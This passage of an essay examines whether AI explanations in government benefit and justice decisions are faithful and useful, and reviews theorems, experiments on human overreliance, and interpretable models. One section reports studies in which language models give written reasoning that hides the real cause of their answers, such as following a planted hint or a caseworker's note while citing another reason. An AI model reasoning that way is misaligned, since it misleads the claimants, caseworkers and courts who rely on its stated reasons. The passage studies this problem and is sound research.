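An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misdescribe how the model calculates them. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of the scores from COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending. Because the linear model used race, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history vary with race in these data, so a model that uses race could imitate COMPAS fairly well even if COMPAS ignores race. She suggests calling such imitations "summaries of predictions". Her objection is about how COMPAS works,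 so an outcome audit would still have to measure whether the scores affect racial groups equally.

### What an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation gives its recipient any information about the model that the decision didn't. If she knows only the general kind of model the agency uses, such as a decision tree, which reaches a result through a series of yes-or-no questions about the file, then the agency's model could be any member of F, the set of all models of that kind. The decision rules out every model in F that would have given her a different result, which leaves the set F_predict. The explanation then rules out every model in F_predict that it doesn't fit, which leaves F_explain.

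If the explanation excludes only a few freak models, she has gained little, so the definition of "informative" is stricter. Take a random sample S of n other people, and list every pattern of outputs that the models in each set could give them. The explanation is informative for samples of that size if

Pr(F_explain|S ⊊ F_predict|S) > 0

Here F_explain|S means the patterns that models in F_explain can produce on the sample, and ⊊ means "is contained in but smaller than". There must be some chance of drawing a sample on which the explanation rules out a pattern that the result alone allowed. If there is no such chance at any sample size, the explanation gives her no certain knowledge of how the model treats anyone else.

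For example, a model that looks only at income refuses a benefit to B, who earns $2,300 a month. The agency tells him that he would have received it if he had earned $2,000. If B knows that the model is a decision tree with a single split, he can work out that the split lies somewhere between $2,000 and $2,300 and that everyone below it gets the benefit, including a person who earns $1,500. He couldn't have worked that out from the refusal alone, because the split might have been at $1,000.

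If the tree can contain any number of questions, he learns almost nothing. One possible tree pays only people who earn within a cent of $2,000, and another pays everyone except people who earn within a cent of $2,300. Both fit his refusal and his explanation. Every combination of payments and refusals remains possible for any list of other people, as long as none of them earns exactly $2,000 or $2,300.

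The agency could fix the explanation by guaranteeing that no smaller change in income would have altered the result, which would make it a strong counterfactual. B would then know that the model rejects everyone with an income between $2,000 and $2,600. The programs used in practice can't give this guarantee because they search for counterfactuals by rules of thumb.

Günther and colleagues prove results of this sort for four kinds of explanation.

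| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on how steep they are | Functions with a limit on steepness and on how fast the steepness changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth, and sums of such trees with one tree per input | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor | Trees of any depth, if the anchor's precision is below 100% | Trees up to a fixed depth, or any tree if the precision is exactly 100% |
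| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth and all continuous functions, if the counterfactual is weak | Trees up to a fixed depth, or any of these models if the counterfactual is strong |

The negative proofs all rely on the fact that a rich enough class of possible models always contains one that fits the explanation while treating the sampled people in any chosen way. This is possible because the part of the model that produces the explanation can be too small to affect any of those people. The same holds for SHAP, even though it draws on the model's outputs over a wide range. SHAP values depend only on the average output and on cases that share at least one exact value with the person's file, and when inputs vary continuously, a random sample almost never contains such a case.

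The negative results still hold if a charity collects explanations from any finite number of claimants, though for anchors this assumes that the rules don't overlap.

The positive results can also be weak. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ end points, and the paper's counting argument implies that a weak counterfactual excludes nothing until the sample is about that large. That is about eight people at depth 3 and more than a million at depth 20. An agency that wants informative explanations should therefore use a shallow model and tell people its depth.

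The theorems concern what a recipient can exclude with certainty, so they don't prove that explanations usually mislead. A model that pays only people within a cent of $2,000 is possible but implausible, and B could reasonably assume that the real model is different. Günther and colleagues leave such arguments about probability to future work. They also accept that an uninformative explanation can give an engineer a useful hint, because the engineer can test it. A claimant who can't run the model has no way to test such a hint.

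The negative results for SHAP also assume inputs that vary continuously, whereas government files are full of yes-or-no entries. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is informative for models that divide the inputs into a fixed grid, if every combination of inputs can occur. The four groups of food assistance applicants form such a grid. Even here, a chart can leave open what the applicant most wants to know. Applicant A's chart shows +0.2 for her earlier claims, +0.1 for her address and 0 for income, starting from an average of 0.5. At least two models would produce it:

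| Earlier claims | Time at address | Agency's model | Another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Under a year | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Two or more | A year or more | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Fewer than two | Under a year | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Fewer than two | A year or more | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If A had lived at her address longer, she would have scored 0.6 in the agency's model and still not received the benefit. In the other model, she would have scored 0.4 and received it. The chart is accurate for both models, so she can't tell from it whether living there longer would have helped.

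### What experiments found

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed sanity checks for saliency maps. One check replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, which wipes out everything the network learned. A map that reflects the network should then look different. Maps made with the plain gradient passed this check, but maps from some popular methods barely changed.

Bordt and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2022 for data in tables. They trained a classifier to recognise breast cancer with 96% accuracy, and trained the same classifier again on random labels. The SHAP charts from the two classifiers were hard to tell apart.

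In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that attention weights in text-processing networks often agreed poorly with gradients, and that they could replace the weights for a given text with very different ones and hardly change the prediction. They concluded that attention is not explanation. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that a network learns its attention weights together with its other weights, so changing them for one text at a time doesn't produce a network that anyone would have trained. They trained complete alternative networks instead. On some datasets attention was unnecessary, since equal weights worked about as well. Where it did matter, the original weights carried useful information that the substitutes lacked. Their reply supports using attention as possible evidence about a network, but not taking the passage with the highest weight as the reason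 for the result.

Rudin shows that a saliency map can explain very little. In her example, a photograph of a dog, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". She criticises researchers for usually publishing only the map for the correct answer, which can make both the map and the network look better than they are.

Different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision. Bordt and colleagues applied four of them to one person's result from a model that predicts income from 12 inputs. SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most to the ninth. Both may be accurate, because the methods measure different things, just as LIME gave A's earlier claims 0.4 and SHAP gave them 0.2. Facts about the model therefore can't determine which chart an agency should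 send.

The reason a person receives can also depend on which of several good models the agency adopted. On a diabetes dataset, Bordt and colleagues found that a linear regression and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP charts could differ even for a patient on whom they agreed. On German credit data, when two models reached the same decision about a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one also worked for the other. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but a claimant who is told that her address counted against her could have received a different reason if the developers had chosen an equally accurate model.

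### Whether a language model's written reasons reflect its computation

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The text reads like a set of reasons, so an agency might be tempted to copy it into a decision letter.

One way to test whether a model's explanation matches how it reached its answer is to plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that favours one answer. If the model switches to that answer, its stated reasoning should mention the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that studies in 2023 and 2025 found models frequently following hints without mentioning them. In a benefits office, a caseworker's note that a claimant "seemed evasive" could act as a hint. The model might refuse her claim because of the note but give missing payslips as the reason.

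Other researchers alter the reasoning, for example by cutting it short, inserting a mistake or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) reports that larger models generally did better on these tests, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports that they did worse. In the original study, Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks, which supports the second account.

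More recent results are mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary language models. That comparison used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which played on a model's tendency to agree with the user. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2025 work in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to reach the answer. It also cites a 2026 finding that reasoning is often "performative", meaning the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer.

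If these findings apply to government work, written reasons deserve more trust in difficult cases that the model has to work through step by step than in routine refusals, where it may reach the answer almost immediately.

*Position* (2026) describes a test that would suit an individual decision. The tester changes the factors described as decisive in the model's reasoning and runs the model again. If the only reason given for a mother losing a week's benefit is that she sent no letter from the hospital, adding the letter to her file should reverse the decision. If the decision stays the same, the stated reason was false or incomplete. A reversal would show that the letter mattered, but the caseworker's note may have mattered too.

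Another possible check is to compare the text with what happens inside the model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks a model's internal states through its layers as it writes, on the hypothesis that faithful and unfaithful reasoning follow different paths. This requires access to those states, which a claimant won't have and an agency that rents a commercial model may not have.

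### Whether a public body is an adversary

The harm from an unreliable explanation depends partly on who supplies it and why. Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative if everyone involved wants the same thing, as when engineers debug a model or a company develops a skin cancer detector with the doctors who will use it. They call a setting adversarial if the explanation's provider and recipient have opposing interests, as when a bank refuses a loan and the customer wants to contest the refusal. In an adversarial setting, the provider can shape the explanation to suit itself, and outsiders may be unable to tell.

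Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner in such a setting should ignore the explanations. She can't check that the explanations have anything to do with the model unless she can submit test cases and see the results. With that access, she can look for discrimination directly in the decisions, although she may need many cases.

Their category of providers includes public entities such as universities. But public bodies have obligations that banks lack. In England and Wales, a public authority defending a judicial review owes the court a duty of candour, which requires it to explain all the relevant facts fully and accurately, including those that damage its own case. In a 1986 judgment, the Court of Appeal described judicial review as a process conducted with the cards face up on the table, and noted that the authority starts with most of them. On that view, the setting is cooperative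 because the authority and the court both want to find out whether the decision was lawful.

The duty covers only part of the problem. The authority owes it to the court once there is a legal challenge, and most people who receive a refusal letter never go to court. Officials may also want to protect a budget, a savings target or a minister's reputation. Even a legitimate motive can create a conflict of interest. For example, when DWP withholds information to avoid helping fraudsters, it also keeps that information from honest claimants.

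An honest official must still choose a reference group for SHAP, and the facts of the case don't determine which one. A candid agency could tell the court which group it used, what the SHAP chart would look like with other groups, and how often its explanations disagree with the model. This would help a judge decide how far to rely on the chart, though it wouldn't make the chart more informative. The negative theorems of Günther and colleagues apply to honest providers as well, because the theorems assume that the provider calculates every explanation exactly as intended.

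Bordt and colleagues point out that a provider has more reason to be truthful if it would lose trust later by giving a false explanation. Auditors, ombudsmen and courts deal with the same agency year after year, but a claimant may ask it for an explanation only once, so the agency has less to lose by giving her a poor one. It makes sense to treat an agency as cooperative when its engineers are looking for faults, and as a potential adversary when it is defending a refusal.

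### Interpretable models and their cost in accuracy

Rudin proposes replacing black-box models in high-stakes decisions with interpretable ones, which need no separate explanation. Her case is partly about fidelity, but she also argues that people can combine an interpretable model with information it lacks. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to add that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. With an open scorecard, they could see at once that the seriousness of the crime was missing.

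Simple models also need fewer entries, so clerks have fewer chances to make a mistake. If each of the 130 or so entries in COMPAS has a 1% chance of a typing error, independently of the others, about 73% of files will contain at least one. Rudin's example of a simple model that matches COMPAS in accuracy has three if-then rules about age and the number of past crimes. She thinks such models are rare partly because a company can't charge much for three rules that anyone can copy.

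Policy has been slow to take up the distinction. Witzel, Gonnet and Snider (2024), in *Explainable AI Policy*, observe that official guidance often overlooks whether an explanation comes from the model itself or from a separate method. (They run a machine-learning company and use the paper to present a technique for building explainable models, so they have an interest in the answer.)

The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) says that accuracy and interpretability generally move in opposite directions, and that rule sets, decision trees and linear models often have modest accuracy, particularly on complex tasks. Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off. As an example of blind belief in it, she reproduces a diagram from DARPA, the American defence research agency, which shows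 accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The diagram has no units on its axes and is not based on data.

Her claim mainly concerns tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or income, and it assumes that analysts can keep improving the data. When she helped to predict electrical failures in New York, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm would have.

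Older comparisons mostly found that interpretable models were only slightly less accurate than black-box models. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work by the statistician David Hand, in which simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks in which black-box models were only somewhat more accurate. It also describes a study of real policy problems that found no direct trade-off. That study only partly supports Rudin, because it also found that interpretable models weren't inherently easier to explain.

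A generalized additive model is an interpretable model that gives each input its own curve and adds up the results, so a reader can look up what any income or length of stay contributes. The food assistance formula is a very simple example. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) evaluated modern versions of these models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, consider those results strong evidence against the presumed trade-off between performance and interpretability.

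Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Two kinds of model, one of them a modern additive model, were consistently the best at predicting a number. But no method was reliably best at sorting cases into two categories, as in flagging a claim for investigation, and a dataset's characteristics didn't indicate which method would do best. An agency that tries one scorecard, finds it inaccurate and buys a black box therefore hasn't tested enough interpretable methods. Testing more takes computing time, since methods designed to find very small models were much slower to train.

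Simple models sometimes perform much worse than black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed cases and false alarms. On four datasets, the better of a logistic regression and a decision tree came within 0.04 of the best black box. On the other three, it fell short by 0.042, 0.098 and 0.190. Logistic regression alone scored 0.358 on one dataset where the best model scored 0.974. The paper's own interpretable network came within 0.07 of the best black box on all seven datasets. But it is still a neural network, and a claimant or judge could hardly redo its calculation as they could with a short scorecard.

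Black-box models are also improving. *TabArena* (2025) tested 16 models on 51 real prediction tasks and found that newer neural networks, including some trained in advance on other data, matched or beat boosted decision trees, long the usual choice. The accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models could therefore be wider than the small one measured with older models.

Before choosing between a scorecard and a black box, an agency can test both on its own past cases. If the scorecard finds almost as much fraud, it is hard to justify using a black box, whose explanations match the model less closely. If the scorecard finds much less, the agency has to weigh the additional fraud it would miss against the difficulty of defending decisions based on a model that nobody can follow. Where the law sets an exact test, such as an income limit, the agency doesn't face this choice, because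 a learned model can at best match a one-line program that applies the test.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* objects that Rudin wrote when agencies could still choose between a black box and an interpretable model. Language models have removed that choice in many areas, it argues, because a decision tree can't replace one. Yet its own proposal suggests that agencies still have some choice. A language model would read an applicant's documents and extract facts such as her income and employment status. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that experts draw up in advance, would then determine whether she is eligible. The paper gives no test results. The language model could still misread a payslip, but the applicant could see the income it had extracted and check it against her own copy.

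## Whether human reviewers use explanations to catch wrong decisions

Agencies often ask their own officials to check a model's output, and hope that explanations will help. For example, if applicant A's chart shows that the model did not use her income, the caseworker should look it up and overturn the refusal.

Explanations help a caseworker catch wrong decisions only if the caseworker is willing to disagree with the model and the explanation makes the model's mistakes easier to find. Researchers have mostly tested these conditions separately.

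### Four ways of misusing advice

Suppose a caseworker reviews 100 of a model's refusals, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. She upholds 76 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. She agrees with the model 91% of the time and gets 81 cases right, one more than the model did. Neither figure shows that she upheld three-quarters of the wrong refusals.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) defines overreliance as agreeing with an AI system when it is wrong. Researchers measure it by looking only at the cases the system got wrong.

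Automation bias is only one possible reason the caseworker upheld those 15 refusals. The files may have been confusing, or she may trust any advice that comes with a number. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, argue that a test for automation bias needs evidence that contradicts the advice, and a comparison group that gets the same advice from a human expert. If people follow the algorithm more often than the expert, at least some of their deference is to the machine rather than to advice in general.

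Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault of rejecting a machine's good advice in favour of one's own judgement. It can be just as dangerous. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system.

| Term | What the reviewer does | What a test has to compare |
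|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | Accepts a wrong output | Her answers and the right answers, in cases the system got wrong |
| Automation bias | Follows a machine despite contrary evidence, or stops looking for such evidence | The same advice from a machine and from a person, with contrary evidence available |
| Selective adherence | Follows advice mainly when it fits her beliefs or stereotypes | The same advice and evidence about people from different groups |
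| Algorithm aversion | Rejects good advice because it comes from a machine | The same correct advice from a machine and from a person |

Kahn and colleagues count any switch to a wrong AI recommendation as automation bias, which would be overreliance under the table's definitions. They also distinguish errors of commission, in which someone acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system raised no alert. The experiments described here concern errors of commission, so they provide little evidence about cases that a model never flags.

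### Whether reviewers defer to algorithms

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc based their experiments on the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher with a good record who lost her job because of an algorithmic score. They asked people in the Netherlands to act as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. Dutch boards can include parents and other volunteers, so ordinary citizens were realistic participants.

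Each teacher had a short written evaluation from a personnel officer and a score out of 10 for future performance. Participants read that the score was 95% accurate. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to believe. Some read that an algorithm had produced the score, and others read that consultants had.

In the first study, with 605 people, 11.5% of those who saw the algorithm's score dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher, compared with 11.9% of those who saw the consultants' score. Nearly as many people in the algorithm group (11.2%) dismissed the teacher whom neither source rated worst, so the score seems to have had little influence. The second study, with 904 people, also found no significant difference between the algorithm group (10.8%) and the consultant group (9.5%).

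The third study surveyed 1,345 civil servants, whose odds of following the score were about half as high when it came from the algorithm as when it came from the consultants. But the survey took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a childcare benefits scandal that involved a discriminatory algorithm. Among the 498 participants who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference was small and not significant (6.9% against 8.8%). The scandal may explain much of the civil servants' caution.

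The second study also tested selective adherence. The lowest-scoring teacher had either a typical Dutch surname or the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% followed the score when it counted against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, and 8.6% when it counted against the Dutch one. This difference was significant on the preregistered one-sided test (p = 0.042), but not on a two-sided test (p = 0.083).

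Most of the gap came from the group that saw the consultants' score, where the figures were 12.9% and 6.2%, compared with 11.6% and 10.6% in the group that saw the algorithm's score. The difference between the two groups' gaps was not significant, but the study is only weak evidence that people follow algorithms selectively. In the third study, the civil servants were less likely to dismiss the Moroccan-Dutch teacher than the Dutch one.

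Court records suggest that selective adherence occurs among real officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Judges were more likely to override a low score for a Black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Releases rose at first, but most of the increase disappeared within a few years as judges gradually returned to their old habits.

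The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would reject discriminatory AI advice on hiring or lending. Some of the advice came from a system designed to be fair and some from a generic system that discriminated. Participants followed both systems equally often. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone did not prevent discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias by nationality.

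In interviews, professionals often put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system. A caseworker whose managers want to reduce spending might face a similar conflict.

Kahn and colleagues studied a task with a right answer that people could check. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or hostile. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their minds. In 2025, the researchers tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

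In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct recommendations far more often, at rates of 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

One problem with this comparison is that the percentages are shares of all these trials, including those in which the advice was right. In a separate analysis of only the trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it in an estimated 8.3% of trials and the public in 18.2%, about twice the earlier rates.

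The more serious problem is that the figures for rejected advice probably include people who had agreed with it from the start. The paper describes an analysis of trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice in each round, would produce about 524 trials with AI advice. The analysis contains 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, whether or not the AI disagreed. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the AI agree and kept her answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Even when the AI did disagree, a cadet may have kept her answer because she was confident in it rather than because she distrusted the AI, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge.

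The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is better supported, but the reason is unclear. They had more training in AI, but they also did better in the practice rounds and took part three years later. Neither group switched significantly more often for the AI than for the human analyst, which is consistent with the first two Dutch studies.

These experiments give little support to the idea that people defer to a machine because it is a machine. They are less reassuring about whether people can tell good advice from bad. The Dutch participants usually overrode the score, but the evidence against it was beside it in the same table. To detect the bias, the professionals in the European study would have had to notice a pattern across many recommendations, because a single recommendation to hire a man doesn't show that a system favours men.

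### Whether explanations help people notice errors

An experiment that measures what an explanation adds needs a group that sees the AI's prediction without the explanation. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) included such a group. Its participants made more accurate decisions with an AI prediction than without one, but adding an explanation made no significant difference. Without the prediction-only group, the researchers could easily have credited the explanation with the whole improvement.

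*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People given an AI prediction and an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. If performance follows a bell curve, the average person with this help did better than about 70% of those without it. People given both outperformed people given only the prediction by 0.09 standard deviations. On the same assumption, the average person with an explanation did better than about 54% of those with only the prediction.

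Even this small advantage may be an overestimate. The average gain was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias from faults such as poor randomisation or selective reporting. In studies with a low risk, it was 0.05, which was not significantly different from zero. When Haag left out the high-risk studies, the overall gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The gain did not differ significantly between types of explanation. The estimates were 0.11 for feature importance, 0.07 for explanations that show similar cases, and −0.02 for counterfactuals.

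An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help in some cases and do harm in others. For example, an explanation might persuade people to accept more right answers and more wrong ones. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports an experiment on predicting people's incomes in which feature importance tended to increase overreliance when the AI was wrong. To find out whether explanations help reviewers catch errors, researchers have to report results separately for right and wrong AI answers.

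*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written in ordinary sentences. Its 320 participants judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. OpenAI's 2024 language model GPT-4o supplied predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

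Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. But people followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and an exploratory analysis suggested that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions. About 30% of participants given no explanation or a neutral one were more accurate than the AI, compared with about 23% of those given either of the two persuasive versions. This difference could be due to chance.

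An agency might still prefer to send such text because people like it. Marusich and colleagues cite earlier work in which general users found a story based on SHAP values more convincing than the values alone in 93% of cases. In their own experiment, the extremely persuasive explanations also made people decide more slowly but no more accurately.

In an ordinary experiment, it can be hard to separate the effect of an explanation from that of the prediction it accompanies. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed them one at a time. They asked 27 people to work out the missing panels in visual patterns. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and then an explanation, and could change their answer after each.

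Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the prediction, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the prediction (from 3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation. The explanation therefore made them more confident without improving their accuracy. A caseworker who becomes more confident in a wrong refusal may be less willing to reconsider it if the applicant complains.

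In a second experiment with similar puzzles, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people different kinds of support and chose puzzles so that the AI was wrong on four out of ten. People who saw explanations written by a language model corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers. Those who saw the probability that the AI assigned to each possible answer corrected 37.5%. The differences between the groups were not quite statistically significant.

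The results were very different for questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission exam, which tests reasoning about short written arguments. The AI was again wrong on four out of ten questions. Each row of the table covers 20 people.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
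| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

People with the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, and they were the only group to score higher than the AI's 60%. This is good evidence that an explanation can improve a review. Cohen and colleagues print identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrected errors, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake, but separate pairwise tests also support the advantage in accuracy. Even this group missed more than half of the wrong answers.

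Discrimination is harder to notice than a mistake in an argument. In *When Bias Backfires*, Kuhl and Bush (2025) asked 294 people to act as hiring managers and choose between pairs of candidates. Participants made 20 choices alone, then 20 with recommendations from a supposed AI assistant, then another 20 alone. The researchers had set the recommendations to favour either men or women. Half of the conditions included a counterfactual explanation, such as that the assistant would have recommended the other candidate if her education had been better.

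When the candidates had similar qualifications, participants followed the recommendation 70% of the time. Only eight of the 294 noticed the gender bias. The explanations can't have helped much, because they mentioned qualifications but never gender. The researchers had also chosen the pairs so that the favoured candidate was better in at least one respect, which ensured a plausible explanation was always available.

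Once the assistant was gone, people who had seen recommendations without explanations continued to favour the gender it had favoured, while people who had seen explanations favoured the other one. Kuhl and Bush regard both as unintended shifts in behaviour. A person who starts to favour women because a machine favoured men is still treating candidates unequally, so the reversal doesn't show that explanations made people fairer.

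### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Some experiments have found large benefits from explanations. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), factory workers inspected products with an AI system's help. When the system highlighted the parts of the image behind its prediction, the workers' median error rate was a fifth of what it was with the prediction alone. Workers can check the highlighted spot on the product for a defect.

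Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a general account of when explanations help. A reviewer can accept the AI's answer, redo the task herself, or use the explanation to check the answer. Accepting takes almost no effort. She will use the explanation only if checking is worth the effort and is easier than redoing the task.

"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five experiments in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations didn't reduce overreliance, meaning acceptance of the AI's wrong answers, when the mazes were easy. They did when the mazes were harder, because checking a suggested route takes much less effort than finding one. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance further, and so did higher payments for correct answers. The paper argues that many earlier studies found no benefit because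 checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task.

The same reasoning applies to A's case. Suppose redoing a food assistance decision takes 20 minutes. A feature importance chart takes a minute to read, but the caseworker still has to go through the payslips to find out whether A is eligible, so the review takes 21 minutes. If the system instead applies the income limit and gives the caseworker this note: "Recorded income $2,190, limit $2,082, payslips on pages 3 and 4," she can turn to those pages, see that A earned only $1,900, and overturn the refusal in three minutes.

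Whether a reviewer checks a decision also depends on how often the system is wrong. If a check always finds an error when there is one, she has a reason to check only when the chance of an error, multiplied by the value she places on finding it, is greater than the effort of checking. Suppose 3% of refusals are wrong. A check takes 3 minutes with the note, so finding an error must be worth more than 100 minutes of her effort. With the chart, a check takes 21 minutes, so finding an error must be worth more than 700 minutes.

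Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets people verify the AI's answer. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions may be very hard to find but are easy to check. They reviewed 29 comparisons from earlier studies for cases where people helped by an AI did better than either the people or the AI alone. In the five comparisons where the explanation let people check the answer, the combination did better. In 21 of the other 24 it didn't, and in the remaining three it did, but it performed equally well without the explanation.

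Fok and Weld found a striking pattern, but they already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking. One of their classifications also looks doubtful now. They listed written explanations of logical reasoning questions among those that don't allow checking. Cohen and colleagues found only modest benefits from the human-written explanations in the same earlier work, but explanations by a newer language model helped a great deal with the same kind of question. Whether people can use an explanation to check an answer therefore seems to depend on how well it is written as well as on the task. The maze experiments are stronger evidence for the general account because the researchers themselves varied how much effort checking took.

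Fok and Weld also consider fidelity largely irrelevant to whether an explanation improves decisions. For example, a language model might write that applicant B's income is over the limit, which is true but had no effect on his score. A caseworker could check the statement and correctly uphold the refusal. The explanation would be useful to an agency that only wants the right outcome, but it would mislead a court that wants to know how the agency made its original decision.

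Many government models make predictions that nobody can check at the time. If a chart attributes a claimant's fraud score to three changes of address, a caseworker can check whether the claimant moved three times, but not whether the claimant will turn out to have committed fraud. Even in a maze, an explanation helps people verify some answers better than others. A marked route to the exit proves that there is a way out, but a route that leads to a dead end doesn't prove that there isn't one.

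An agency can also force reviewers to think, for instance by delaying the explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, an earlier study found that such measures reduced reliance on wrong predictions but also on right ones, so overall performance was no better than without AI help. Participants did best under the conditions they liked least, which would make the measures hard to maintain in an office.

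### From experiments to officials with quotas

Most participants in these studies were volunteers who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task with no consequences for anyone. Officials know their rules and cases much better, and may take more care because a person's income depends on the decision. The factory study gives some reason for optimism because it tested people on their own work. The study of Dutch civil servants is less informative because they judged imaginary teachers rather than the kind of cases they handled at work.

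Other differences suggest that officials would do worse. An official with a daily quota loses time on every careful review. In the maze experiments, people relied less on wrong answers when they earned more for being right, whereas a quota rewards speed. If the official must also justify in writing every decision to depart from the model, but not decisions to agree with it, catching an error takes her even longer.

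Errors are also much rarer in a good system than in an experiment. Cohen and colleagues set the AI to be wrong 40% of the time, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A caseworker who has found the model right 200 times in a row will probably look less closely at the next case.

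When errors are rare, a reviewer can also do more harm than good. The best group in the LSAT experiment corrected 47.5% of wrong answers and accepted 89.2% of right ones. If a caseworker had the same rates and reviewed 1,000 refusals, of which 30 were wrong, she would correct about 14 and wrongly overturn about 105. An agency that counted only the refusals she overturned might wrongly conclude that she was an excellent check on the model.

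Officials seldom find out whether their decisions were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this feedback matters a great deal. They re-analysed 74 studies, comparing people working with AI against either the people or the AI alone, whichever performed better. When people saw explanations but never learned the correct answers, the combination did worse by 0.31 standard deviations. When they got both explanations and correct answers, it did better by 0.30, although the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit.

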